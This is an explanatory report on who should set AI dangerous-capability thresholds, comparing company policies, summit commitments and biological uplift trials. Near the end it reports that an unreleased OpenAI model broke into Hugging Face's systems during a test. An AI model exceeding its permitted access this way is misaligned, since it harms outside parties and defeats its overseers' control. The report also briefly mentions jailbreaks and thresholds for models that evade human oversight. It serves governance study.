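# Who Should Decide Which AI Capabilities Are Dangerous

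## Dangerous-capability thresholds and the two questions behind them

A dangerous-capability threshold describes a level of ability at which an AI model is considered too risky to build or release without extra protection. Frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, began publishing these thresholds in 2023, and some governments have since put their own into law. Most thresholds concern help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that accelerate AI research or escape human control. Developers disagree about where to set the thresholds, and many people outside the companies doubt that developers should set them alone.

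### From a test to a release

Suppose a model might help a novice make a biological weapon. Before releasing it, the developer runs evaluations, which test what the model can do. Testers may ask the model about the steps where beginners usually fail. They may also give one group of volunteers the model and another only the internet, then compare how far each gets. The difference between the groups is the model's uplift.

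The developer then compares the results with a threshold it wrote down earlier. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold for this case at systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

A developer can still sell a model that crosses that threshold. Anthropic's policy pairs the threshold with safeguards, including filters that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Finally, the developer chooses a release condition. It can keep the model for its own staff, admit vetted users, sell access to the public, or publish the weights for anyone to download. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*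 (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can copy an open-weight model, retrain it and strip out its safety layers, a risk that paid access does not carry.

Anthropic went through these steps in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the company reported "substantially increased risk" in parts of the path to a biological weapon. Anthropic released the model with a stricter tier of protection against weight theft and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its refusals. OpenAI reached a comparable point in cybersecurity in September 2026. Its *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model met the threshold OpenAI calls Critical, meaning that with the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person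 guiding each step. OpenAI attached stronger safeguards to the release.

Each company had written its own threshold, decided whether its model had crossed it, and chosen the response. Newman and colleagues, AI security researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, called the same arrangement at Google "chilling". Google had disclosed that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks, set below the threshold itself. The researchers welcomed the disclosure but objected that nobody outside Google had any say in what came before or after it.

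### The kinds of threshold

A **compute threshold** is a number of operations used in training, above which a model gets extra scrutiny. It is easy to measure and outsiders can check it. It works as a warning sign because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, points out that better algorithms let developers build risky models with less computation, so a compute threshold can miss a small dangerous model while giving evaluators many large harmless ones to examine. The Forum would use compute thresholds only as a first filter.

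A **capability threshold** describes an ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt once a model has it. The Forum's example is a system that gives clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers can test for such an ability more or less directly, which largely explains why this type of threshold is the most common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve company policies. Nine of them contain capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development.

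A capability threshold poorly reflects the circumstances around a model. The same ability does much less damage when users must pass identity checks than when anyone can download the model, but the threshold may not account for this difference. Meta has tried to focus more directly on harm by starting from an outcome it wants to prevent, writing scenarios that lead to it, and asking whether its model would uniquely enable one of them. The word "uniquely" makes this a question of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. Any estimate of marginal risk depends on the baseline, and a baseline of textbooks and search engines gives a different answer from one that includes rival models.

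A **risk threshold** limits the probability and severity of harm. A hypothetical one might cap the annual chance of an attack that kills a thousand people at 1 in 100,000. This type of threshold comes closest to what people care about. Aviation regulators use it when they set acceptable probabilities of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have long records of flights and a good understanding of how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that AI developers lack comparable historical data and may face new kinds of failure. Some researchers would set the risk threshold first and then work out which capability would breach it, but this still requires estimating the risk.

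A **red line** prohibits a capability or behaviour regardless of safeguards. This avoids arguments about whether the safeguards are good enough, but it also forbids some systems that good safeguards might have made tolerable. Somebody still has to test whether a model has crossed the line.

These definitions are not settled. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, define red lines as unacceptable "regardless of mitigations", but they warn that no definition has universal acceptance. In a statement carried by the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, instead used the term for the point where development becomes unacceptably dangerous "without adequate mitigation", which is closer to a capability threshold. Two governments could therefore endorse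 red lines and mean different policies. Practitioners also use "capability threshold" differently, some to mean an ability together with its safeguards and others to mean the ability alone.

### Can the model do it, and how much risk is too much

Whether a model can help a novice make a weapon is a question of measurement, so testers who use the same method on the same model should get roughly the same result, whatever they think of AI. Deciding how much added risk is acceptable requires judgement, because it means weighing a small chance of many deaths against benefits such as faster medical research. Most of the people who would bear the risk would not earn the profits. Skill at building and testing models helps a great deal with the measurement, but people who have it have no special standing on the trade-off.

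Developers recognise the difference. Google DeepMind (2025) lists analyses of model capabilities separately from "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" when describing its risk assessments. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of the companies that now set most of the thresholds, goes further and argues that setting risk thresholds involves difficult normative trade-offs, which should be the subject of a multilateral discussion.

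In practice the two questions are hard to separate. Anthropic's threshold for novices depends on whether a model would help them "significantly". Suppose a trial found that volunteers completed 30% of the necessary steps with a model and 20% without it. Two reviewers could accept both figures and still disagree about whether the help was significant, and no further trial would settle their disagreement. Safeguards raise the same difficulty. A developer can measure how many hours skilled testers need to get past a filter, but someone has to decide how many hours are enough.

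Measurement gets harder near a threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model so that it would not rely on those assessments alone. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to leave measurement to developers and judgement to society. When the tests stop giving clear answers, the developer's staff end up making judgements that are presented as measurements, while their employer is waiting to release a product.

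Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. In its policy, it acknowledges that one actor's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and concludes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate.

### Why a line drawn alone protects little

If one developer blocks questions about pathogens and a rival with an equally able model does not, someone who wants a weapon will use the rival's model. The careful developer loses some customers, and the public is hardly safer. Economists call this a collective action problem because all the developers might prefer that everyone block these questions, but each has reason not to go first.

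The three leading developers each acknowledge a version of it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* states that its measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI takes account of other developers through the idea of marginal risk. If every developer adopts that idea, each release by a competitor lowers the added risk of the next one, so the whole industry could gradually pass a threshold without any company having decided to.

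Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company will not commit to the recommendations unilaterally. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, the company justified this version mainly as a response to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it grants that this situation "has not yet arisen".

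The argument is convincing for misuse by outsiders, who can switch to another developer's model, but weaker for dangers that start inside a company. A developer that watches its own AI agents closely, or guards its model weights well, removes a hazard even if no other developer does the same, and Google DeepMind's framework applies the argument only to "certain mitigations". Developers also have an obvious commercial interest in concluding that restraint is futile unless everyone adopts it.

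Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued that one company's good practice can spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asked new recruits to tell the firms they had turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic, and that those firms then took more interest in that practice. This is his own account of his company's influence, and it is hard to check. But he also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and the essay mainly proposes legislation. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* had called for collective action among developers combined with government intervention.

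Differences in wording make the race harder to see. Anterola and colleagues argue that when outsiders cannot compare or audit thresholds, a company can adopt a looser trigger and still claim to meet the same commitments as its competitors. Those competitors then feel pressure to loosen their own. They propose a common floor, a minimum threshold for all developers that any of them may make stricter for itself.

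### Bletchley, Seoul and the missing common standard

Governments first took up these risks together in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government. The declaration recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on their developers, while also giving governments, civil society and academia a role. It set no thresholds, and in effect the signatories agreed to measure the risks together but left each government to judge them. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and "respective" policies, which might differ with national circumstances.

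The idea of setting thresholds in advance was already circulating. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published the same autumn, described a practice in which companies specify risk thresholds, commit to protections at each one, and prepare to pause if the protections are missing. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to do much the same. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

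In the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each also promised to explain how it had set the thresholds and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them. The companies could define thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards, setting of use or other factors, provided someone could assess whether a model had breached them.

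The text is uneven on consultation. Companies should set their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", which it does not define, including their home governments "as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it is headquartered, so most of the world's governments have no claim to be consulted. In assessing models, companies should also consider results from independent evaluators and from bodies their governments choose. They need only explain how, "if at all", they involve civil society, academics and the public in assessing risks and the adequacy of their frameworks, so a company could meet this commitment by disclosing that it involves none of them.

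Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union, meeting in Seoul the next day, also planned to identify thresholds for severe risk, working with companies, civil society and academia. Their plan, set out in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), was to develop the thresholds in the hope of having proposals ready before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They singled out models that could meaningfully help non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons, and models able to evade human oversight. China joined the discussions but is not among the signatories listed in the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

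Many companies went on to publish frameworks, but no common standard followed. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues found in January 2026 that nobody had published a single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds of the kind the ministers had in mind. Six months later, Anterola and colleagues still described company thresholds as fragmented, with limited justification.

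Several parties could set the thresholds instead of developers or alongside them. Developers know their models best but have the most to gain from lenient thresholds. Industry bodies can bring competitors together, although Newman and colleagues doubt their independence because frontier developers provide nearly all their funding. National agencies, such as the AI safety institutes that governments began setting up around the time of the Bletchley summit, can test models and have none of their own to sell. Legislatures can make a threshold binding within their own territory, and international bodies can extend it to other countries if enough states consent. Independent scientists can check the measurements if they have access to the models. Even if the public can't interpret evaluation reports, it has a claim to a say because it would bear much of the harm from a badly set threshold.

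## What the companies' written thresholds say

Developers can rewrite their own policies, so any comparison of them has to start with dates. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic listed version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as current. That version took effect on 8 July and was the fifth that year. The thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* date from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was replacing the framework because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the framework to classify its Astra model. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

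### Help with biological weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI set their lower biological thresholds in nearly the same place. Both thresholds concern people who want to make a weapon that already exists. Anthropic's covers people with "basic technical backgrounds", and OpenAI's, called High, covers novices with a basic background in a relevant field. The number of possible attackers is a large part of the concern. Anthropic explained in 2025 that its scenario involves many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak that works on any question is more likely to lead to this than theft of the model's weights.

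OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were common, while Anthropic gives no baseline for this threshold, only the word "significantly". A fixed year prevents rivals' releases from making a model look less risky, but a 2021 baseline gets harder to test as time passes, because volunteers in a comparison group now search an internet that contains a lot of AI-written text.

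An outsider could not tell from the policies alone whether a model had crossed either threshold. They would also need trial results and a view on how much help is too much. Anthropic said in the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (the document that describes the model's tests and safeguards) that its lower threshold is hard to judge. Its policy also says that the company "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

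The companies differ on more capable attackers. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources. Since May 2026 its upper threshold has instead concerned whether a model could replace scarce human experts in work on new weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Without the model, this team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it lets the team design and use a new weapon without that specialist, and the weapon could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic's baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

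OpenAI's Critical level also covers new threats, but a model can reach it either by helping an expert create one or by using laboratory equipment to carry out the whole process without human involvement. A model that made a leading virologist much more productive might reach OpenAI's level but not Anthropic's, because a team that includes the virologist already has the specialist Anthropic's threshold is about.

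Anthropic's upper threshold is unusually precise, but nobody can test it directly, because no evaluator can ask a team to build a pandemic weapon. Testers have to use harmless substitutes, and a reader of the policy cannot predict which ones Anthropic will choose or what score would count as crossing the threshold.

### Cyberattacks

The differences are larger in cybersecurity, where Anterola and colleagues compared the three companies' wording. Anthropic has no cybersecurity threshold. In its May 2025 policy, it named cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but described both the threshold and the safeguards as "not clear at present". It dropped the category in the February 2026 rewrite and has not restored it in the four versions since. Anthropic still tests its models' cyber abilities and can restrict a model that worries it, but outsiders have no written commitment to compare its decision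 with.

OpenAI has two levels. A model reaches High if it can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if, with tools, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the defenders) "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Google DeepMind has one level, for a model that helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

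Anterola and colleagues call OpenAI's wording capability-oriented and Google DeepMind's outcome-oriented. If testers showed that a model could break into a well-run company's network unaided, that would almost be enough for OpenAI's High level. Google DeepMind would also have to estimate how many attackers would use the model, how much damage they would do, and how much of that damage they could have done without generative AI, its stated baseline. If defenders quickly used the same model to repair their systems, the added harm might never become severe. Meta's policy also depends on such estimates because it starts from the outcomes Meta wants to prevent.

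Thresholds that describe a capability are easier for outsiders to check. A security firm with access to the model could build a protected network and test whether the model gets in, although the firm and OpenAI might disagree about whether the network was "reasonably" protected. To check Google DeepMind's threshold, the firm would also need the company's estimates of attackers and damage. The drawback of capability thresholds is that a model can cross one without adding much harm.

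Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, so a common floor looks feasible for that harm. They found no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level at either of the other two companies.

The case of Astra, the first model to reach that level, shows how much room the wording leaves for interpretation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, reported only preliminary evidence that Astra might qualify. By 1 September, the company had run more evaluations and decided that it did. But the September announcement summarized the threshold more loosely than the framework defines it. The framework requires exploits "of all severity levels" in critical systems, with no human intervention. The announcement refers to "many well-protected systems" and to a model that works "without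 a person guiding each step". A model that needs occasional human intervention would fit the summary but arguably not the framework. OpenAI was probably simplifying, and here a looser reading leads to more caution. Still, anyone who wanted to dispute the classification would first have to find out which wording the company had applied.

The table compares the thresholds by whom the model helps, what it makes possible and what the company compares it with.

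| Threshold | Who gets help | What the model makes possible | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training | A chemical or biological weapon with potential for catastrophic damage | None given |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team that lacks a leading specialist | A new weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19 | Best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, biology, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
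| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Highly dangerous new threats, or the whole production process without people | None given |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Not specified | High-impact attacks that add severe expected harm | No generative AI |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Not specified | Automated attacks on reasonably protected targets, or automated discovery and use of flaws | None given |
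| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Anyone with a general goal, or nobody | Unaided zero-day exploits in many critical systems, or new kinds of attack | None given |
| Anthropic, cyber | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

### Automated AI research

Anthropic has had particular trouble defining its threshold for models that speed up AI research itself. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. A model can also cross it if AI progress doubles in speed, for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3), and a doubled year would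 bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July change covers cases where AI tools do much of the research but overall progress is no faster because something else, such as a shortage of chips, is holding it back. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, since the trend might continue without accelerating. It acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Outsiders could follow the overall pace of progress from public benchmarks, but they could not easily see how much of it came from automated research inside Anthropic.

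### What crossing a threshold leads to

OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

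Anthropic commits itself to much less than it recommends for the industry. If a model crosses the threshold for novel weapons, the company will extend its existing level of protection to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting such threats early. It recommends that all developers have protections that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, including security at roughly level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND.

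Anthropic does promise to delay a model in some circumstances. If it had a model that could automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would wait until it could argue strongly that it had contained catastrophic risk. If every competitor with such a model had strong safety measures, Anthropic would match them or wait until it could. Both promises depend on knowing what competitors are doing, and Anthropic expects that it often won't know.

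Anthropic must arrange a full external review only after a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and only if the public version of the company's risk report leaves out important information. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, can also request a review. The reviewers see a nearly unredacted version of the report, may publish their disagreements, and cannot have a financial interest in the company. They would have a far better chance than other outsiders of telling whether a model had crossed a threshold, but crossing a biological threshold does not by itself require a review.

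OpenAI's newest safeguards depend less on capability thresholds, which offer no protection against an ability that nobody has noticed. In July 2026, during a test, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

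OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, instead ties safeguards to the stage a model has reached. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sealed environment. Before staff use it for ordinary work, the company tests whether it behaves as intended, and then monitors it closely. For public release, it adds protection against misuse. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI reviews safety between stages and may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. The post does not change the definitions of High and Critical, and somebody at OpenAI still has to decide when evidence falls short.

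OpenAI said in September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that it was writing a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risk. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which may define catastrophic risk differently from the Preparedness Framework, so an outsider who accuses OpenAI of crossing a threshold has to specify which document they mean.

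### How Anthropic's promises have changed

Anthropic keeps a public changelog for its policy. Until October 2024, the policy specified evaluations in advance. Anthropic then began requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than necessary. It also dropped its required sixfold safety margin between the models it tested and the threshold, because the science of evaluations could not support such an exact figure.

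These are good reasons, but the change made breaches harder to spot. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the original policy, it reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It could find these lapses because the policy was specific, whereas nobody could find such an exact breach of a recommendation to make "a strong argument".

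In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people its stricter security standard must protect against. The company argued that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk from novices, which came mainly from jailbreaks. That may well be right, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement just before it was due to apply to Claude Opus 4, which was released under the standard that month.

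The largest change was the February 2026 rewrite, which dropped Anthropic's unconditional promise to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists further changes to the thresholds for AI research and novel weapons since the previous report, so a reader comparing the two reports has to check whether a difference comes from the model or from a new threshold definition.

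### Twelve policies compared

METR compared twelve company policies and found that they share much of their structure. Besides the capability thresholds and conditions for halting development, Anterola and colleagues cite METR's findings that nine policies set conditions for halting deployment, nine set how often the company must run evaluations, and all twelve include some way of holding the company accountable. METR added that each policy still "reflects a distinct approach to AI risk management". These counts show only whether a policy contains an element, so a vague promise to halt counts as much as a firm one.

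Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They did the scoring in December 2025, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could do much better by adopting what other companies already do.

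The marks for risk tolerance are especially relevant to who should decide. Every company scored below 25% on defining its tolerance, which amounts to a risk threshold. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. The companies have written much more about what models might do than about how much danger they are willing to impose on other people. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without a stated tolerance still has one, implied by its choice of safeguards. An implied tolerance is harder for outsiders to examine.

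The researchers also found that most companies used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", even for decisions as important as pausing development. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but such vague wording makes it unclear what would count as a violation.

The percentages call for some caution. SaferAI's benchmark builds on a proposal by one of the study's researchers, and companies in a young industry were likely to score badly against aviation's standards. The study graded written commitments, so companies get no credit for doing more than they promise. The researchers also scored Anthropic before its February 2026 rewrite, so its score doesn't reflect the weaker promise, the new risk reports or the external review.

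## Trials of how much AI helps with biological weapons

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to do the same task with a model or with only the internet. Anthropic uses the internet for comparison because it is the most accessible alternative. Graders score the work without knowing which group it came from. If people with the model average 60% and people without it average 30%, the uplift is 2x.

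Random assignment stops the better biologists from ending up in one group, and blind scoring stops a grader who expects the model to help from grading its users generously. Careful researchers also register in advance what result would worry them, so that they can't pick a convenient threshold after seeing the scores. Participants either write a plan, which specialists grade, or do safe laboratory work that calls for similar skills, so nobody makes a weapon.

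### Trials on paper

RAND ran an early trial in 2024 in which people playing attackers wrote plans with or without an AI model. It found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were, as Anterola and colleagues recount. That result applies to the much weaker models of the time.

Anthropic got a very different result in May 2025, when it tested Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The group with the model used a version without safeguards, so that refusals would not hide its abilities. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25% and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Every participant still made at least one critical error.

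Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. The trial could not have shown a fivefold uplift, because five times the control group's 25% is 125%, though Anthropic also had an alternative threshold based on raw scores. The comparison with the 2.8 threshold is also uncertain. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 percentage points around each average. If that margin describes the spread among participants, and each group had nine people, the true uplift could plausibly be between about 1.8 and 3.6 times.

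In separate trials, people with PhDs wrote a laboratory plan for a difficult piece of virology. The uplift was 1.82 times with Opus 4 and 1.97 times with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Anthropic had registered in advance that an uplift of more than 2 times would be an important signal. The published figures imply that the internet-only group averaged about 34% in the Opus 4.5 trial, and if that group had scored half a percentage point lower, the uplift would have passed 2 times. The two results are hard to compare because the Opus 4 groups had two days and the Opus 4.5 groups had four.

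Anthropic's second threshold for the same trial was based on critical failures, errors that would each probably make the plan unworkable. Graders counted these out of a possible 18, and an average below 4.5 would also have been an important signal. By April 2026, when Anthropic reported its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, it had tightened the threshold for a notable result to an average below 1.8.

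| Model people used | Average critical failures, out of 18 | Below 4.5 (2025 mark) | Below 1.8 (2026 mark) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.4 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.8 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | No | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 | Yes | No |

Mythos Preview would have met the old mark but missed the new one. Anthropic had warned in 2025 that the old marks were very conservative and might change, and it justified the new one on the grounds that the task follows a published procedure. It also reclassified the trial's result from evidence about help for state weapons programmes in 2025 to evidence about known weapons in 2026, for which its models already had safeguards. These changes may well be sensible, but Anthropic made them while testing its own models.

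Anthropic tried another design with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI models, worked out how to defend a crop against a hypothetical disease. Three of the pairs included a plant disease specialist. Two of the three pairs without a specialist beat all three pairs with one, which suggested to Anthropic that the model had made up for the missing knowledge. Graders estimated the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the pairs did it in 16 hours.

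Anthropic considered this exercise its strongest evidence that the model might be approaching the threshold for novel weapons, which concerns whether a model can replace rare specialists. But the exercise included only six pairs, and all of them had the model, so it could not measure uplift by comparing them with pairs who lacked it. In a more conventional trial of Mythos 5, five teams of non-experts planned a catastrophic scenario, and every plan had at least one critical gap.

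### The Virology Capabilities Test

Trials with people are slow, so developers also give models written tests. Several companies use the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. Most of the questions include images. In the hardest version, a model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. This scoring rule helps explain why human experts average only about 22%.

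The leading models now score more than twice that. Anterola and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 52%. Anthropic reported 57% for Mythos Preview and, two months later, 56% for Mythos 5.

Testers call a test saturated when models do so well on it that the score stops being informative, but they disagree about when this happens. Anthropic considered the virology test saturated in May 2025, because even its older model Claude Sonnet 3.7 had outscored the experts. Anterola and colleagues consider it unsaturated, since a score of 52% leaves a lot of room for improvement. Both views make sense, because the test has two uses. Testers can still use it to compare models' knowledge of virology. Developers also used to cite scores below the experts' as evidence that a model was safe, but their best models no longer score that low.

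### Novices at the laboratory bench

A model may answer many virology questions correctly without being able to get a beginner through an experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of whether large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots, can do this. The research group Active Site, in Massachusetts, ran the study with 153 people, most of them undergraduates with little laboratory experience. Earlier laboratory studies had involved ten people or fewer.

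In the summer of 2025, 153 people worked for eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled a virology workflow. Seventy-seven could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous exchanges. The other 76 had only the internet. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed the groups' work together, so the assessors could not tell who had used a model.

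Four people with the models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. There were some signs that the models helped. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without, though the gap narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that people with models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

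This result doesn't show that models are useless to novices. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. So few people completed them that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The estimated range for the models' effect on a typical task includes both no help and an uplift of 2 times, the threshold Anthropic used for its expert trial. The models tested were also far weaker than those available in late 2026.

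Still, the benefit was much smaller than the models' scores on written tests would suggest. Soon after the release of Opus 4, Ho and Berg had questioned whether developers' tests measured the real danger (*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, 2025). Hong and colleagues cite them in saying that such tests leave out hands-on skill. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a delicate movement is easier to learn by watching it than by reading a description.

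Another likely reason is that experts write the test questions in precise technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. On one of the more technical tasks, the models often gave incorrect answers. People with models ordered their first materials sooner than people without them, but were about equally likely to order the right ones.

Some participants may have used the models badly. Forty percent of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the problem. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so using them more would probably not have closed the gap alone.

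It is also unclear how much of a barrier hands-on skill is. More than half of the participants who had only the internet succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult for beginners. The experts Anthropic surveyed generally agreed that hands-on skill is important, though some thought it might be overstated as a barrier.

Real attackers would face problems that the participants did not, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. They might also have more time, better models and more practice using them. One of the trial's senior researchers, writing for METR (2026), acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the danger.

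### Safeguards without proof

When Anthropic released Opus 4, it had not established whether the model had crossed its threshold for helping novices. Most of its tests were what it calls rule-out tests. A low score shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but a high score doesn't prove that it has one. The uplift of 2.53 times was below the 2.8 mark, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the danger.

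Anthropic therefore applied its stricter protections as a precaution, which its policy at the time required. A model needed the protections if it had reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was far enough below. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, one of the company's leading scientists, said that when it was unsure, it wanted to "bias towards caution". Anthropic could relax the protections later if further tests showed that the model didn't need them.

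OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5 in August 2025, treating the model as if it had reached the company's High level for biology. Anterola and colleagues quote the company as saying it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level.

This approach moves the burden of proof by requiring safeguards until someone has shown that the model is not dangerous. A developer must therefore add them after an inconclusive trial, whereas it could release the model without them if they were required only once someone had shown that the model was dangerous. A developer that finds the safeguards expensive then has a good reason to pay for better tests. But the filters also block some legitimate scientific questions, perhaps to guard against an ability that the model doesn't have.

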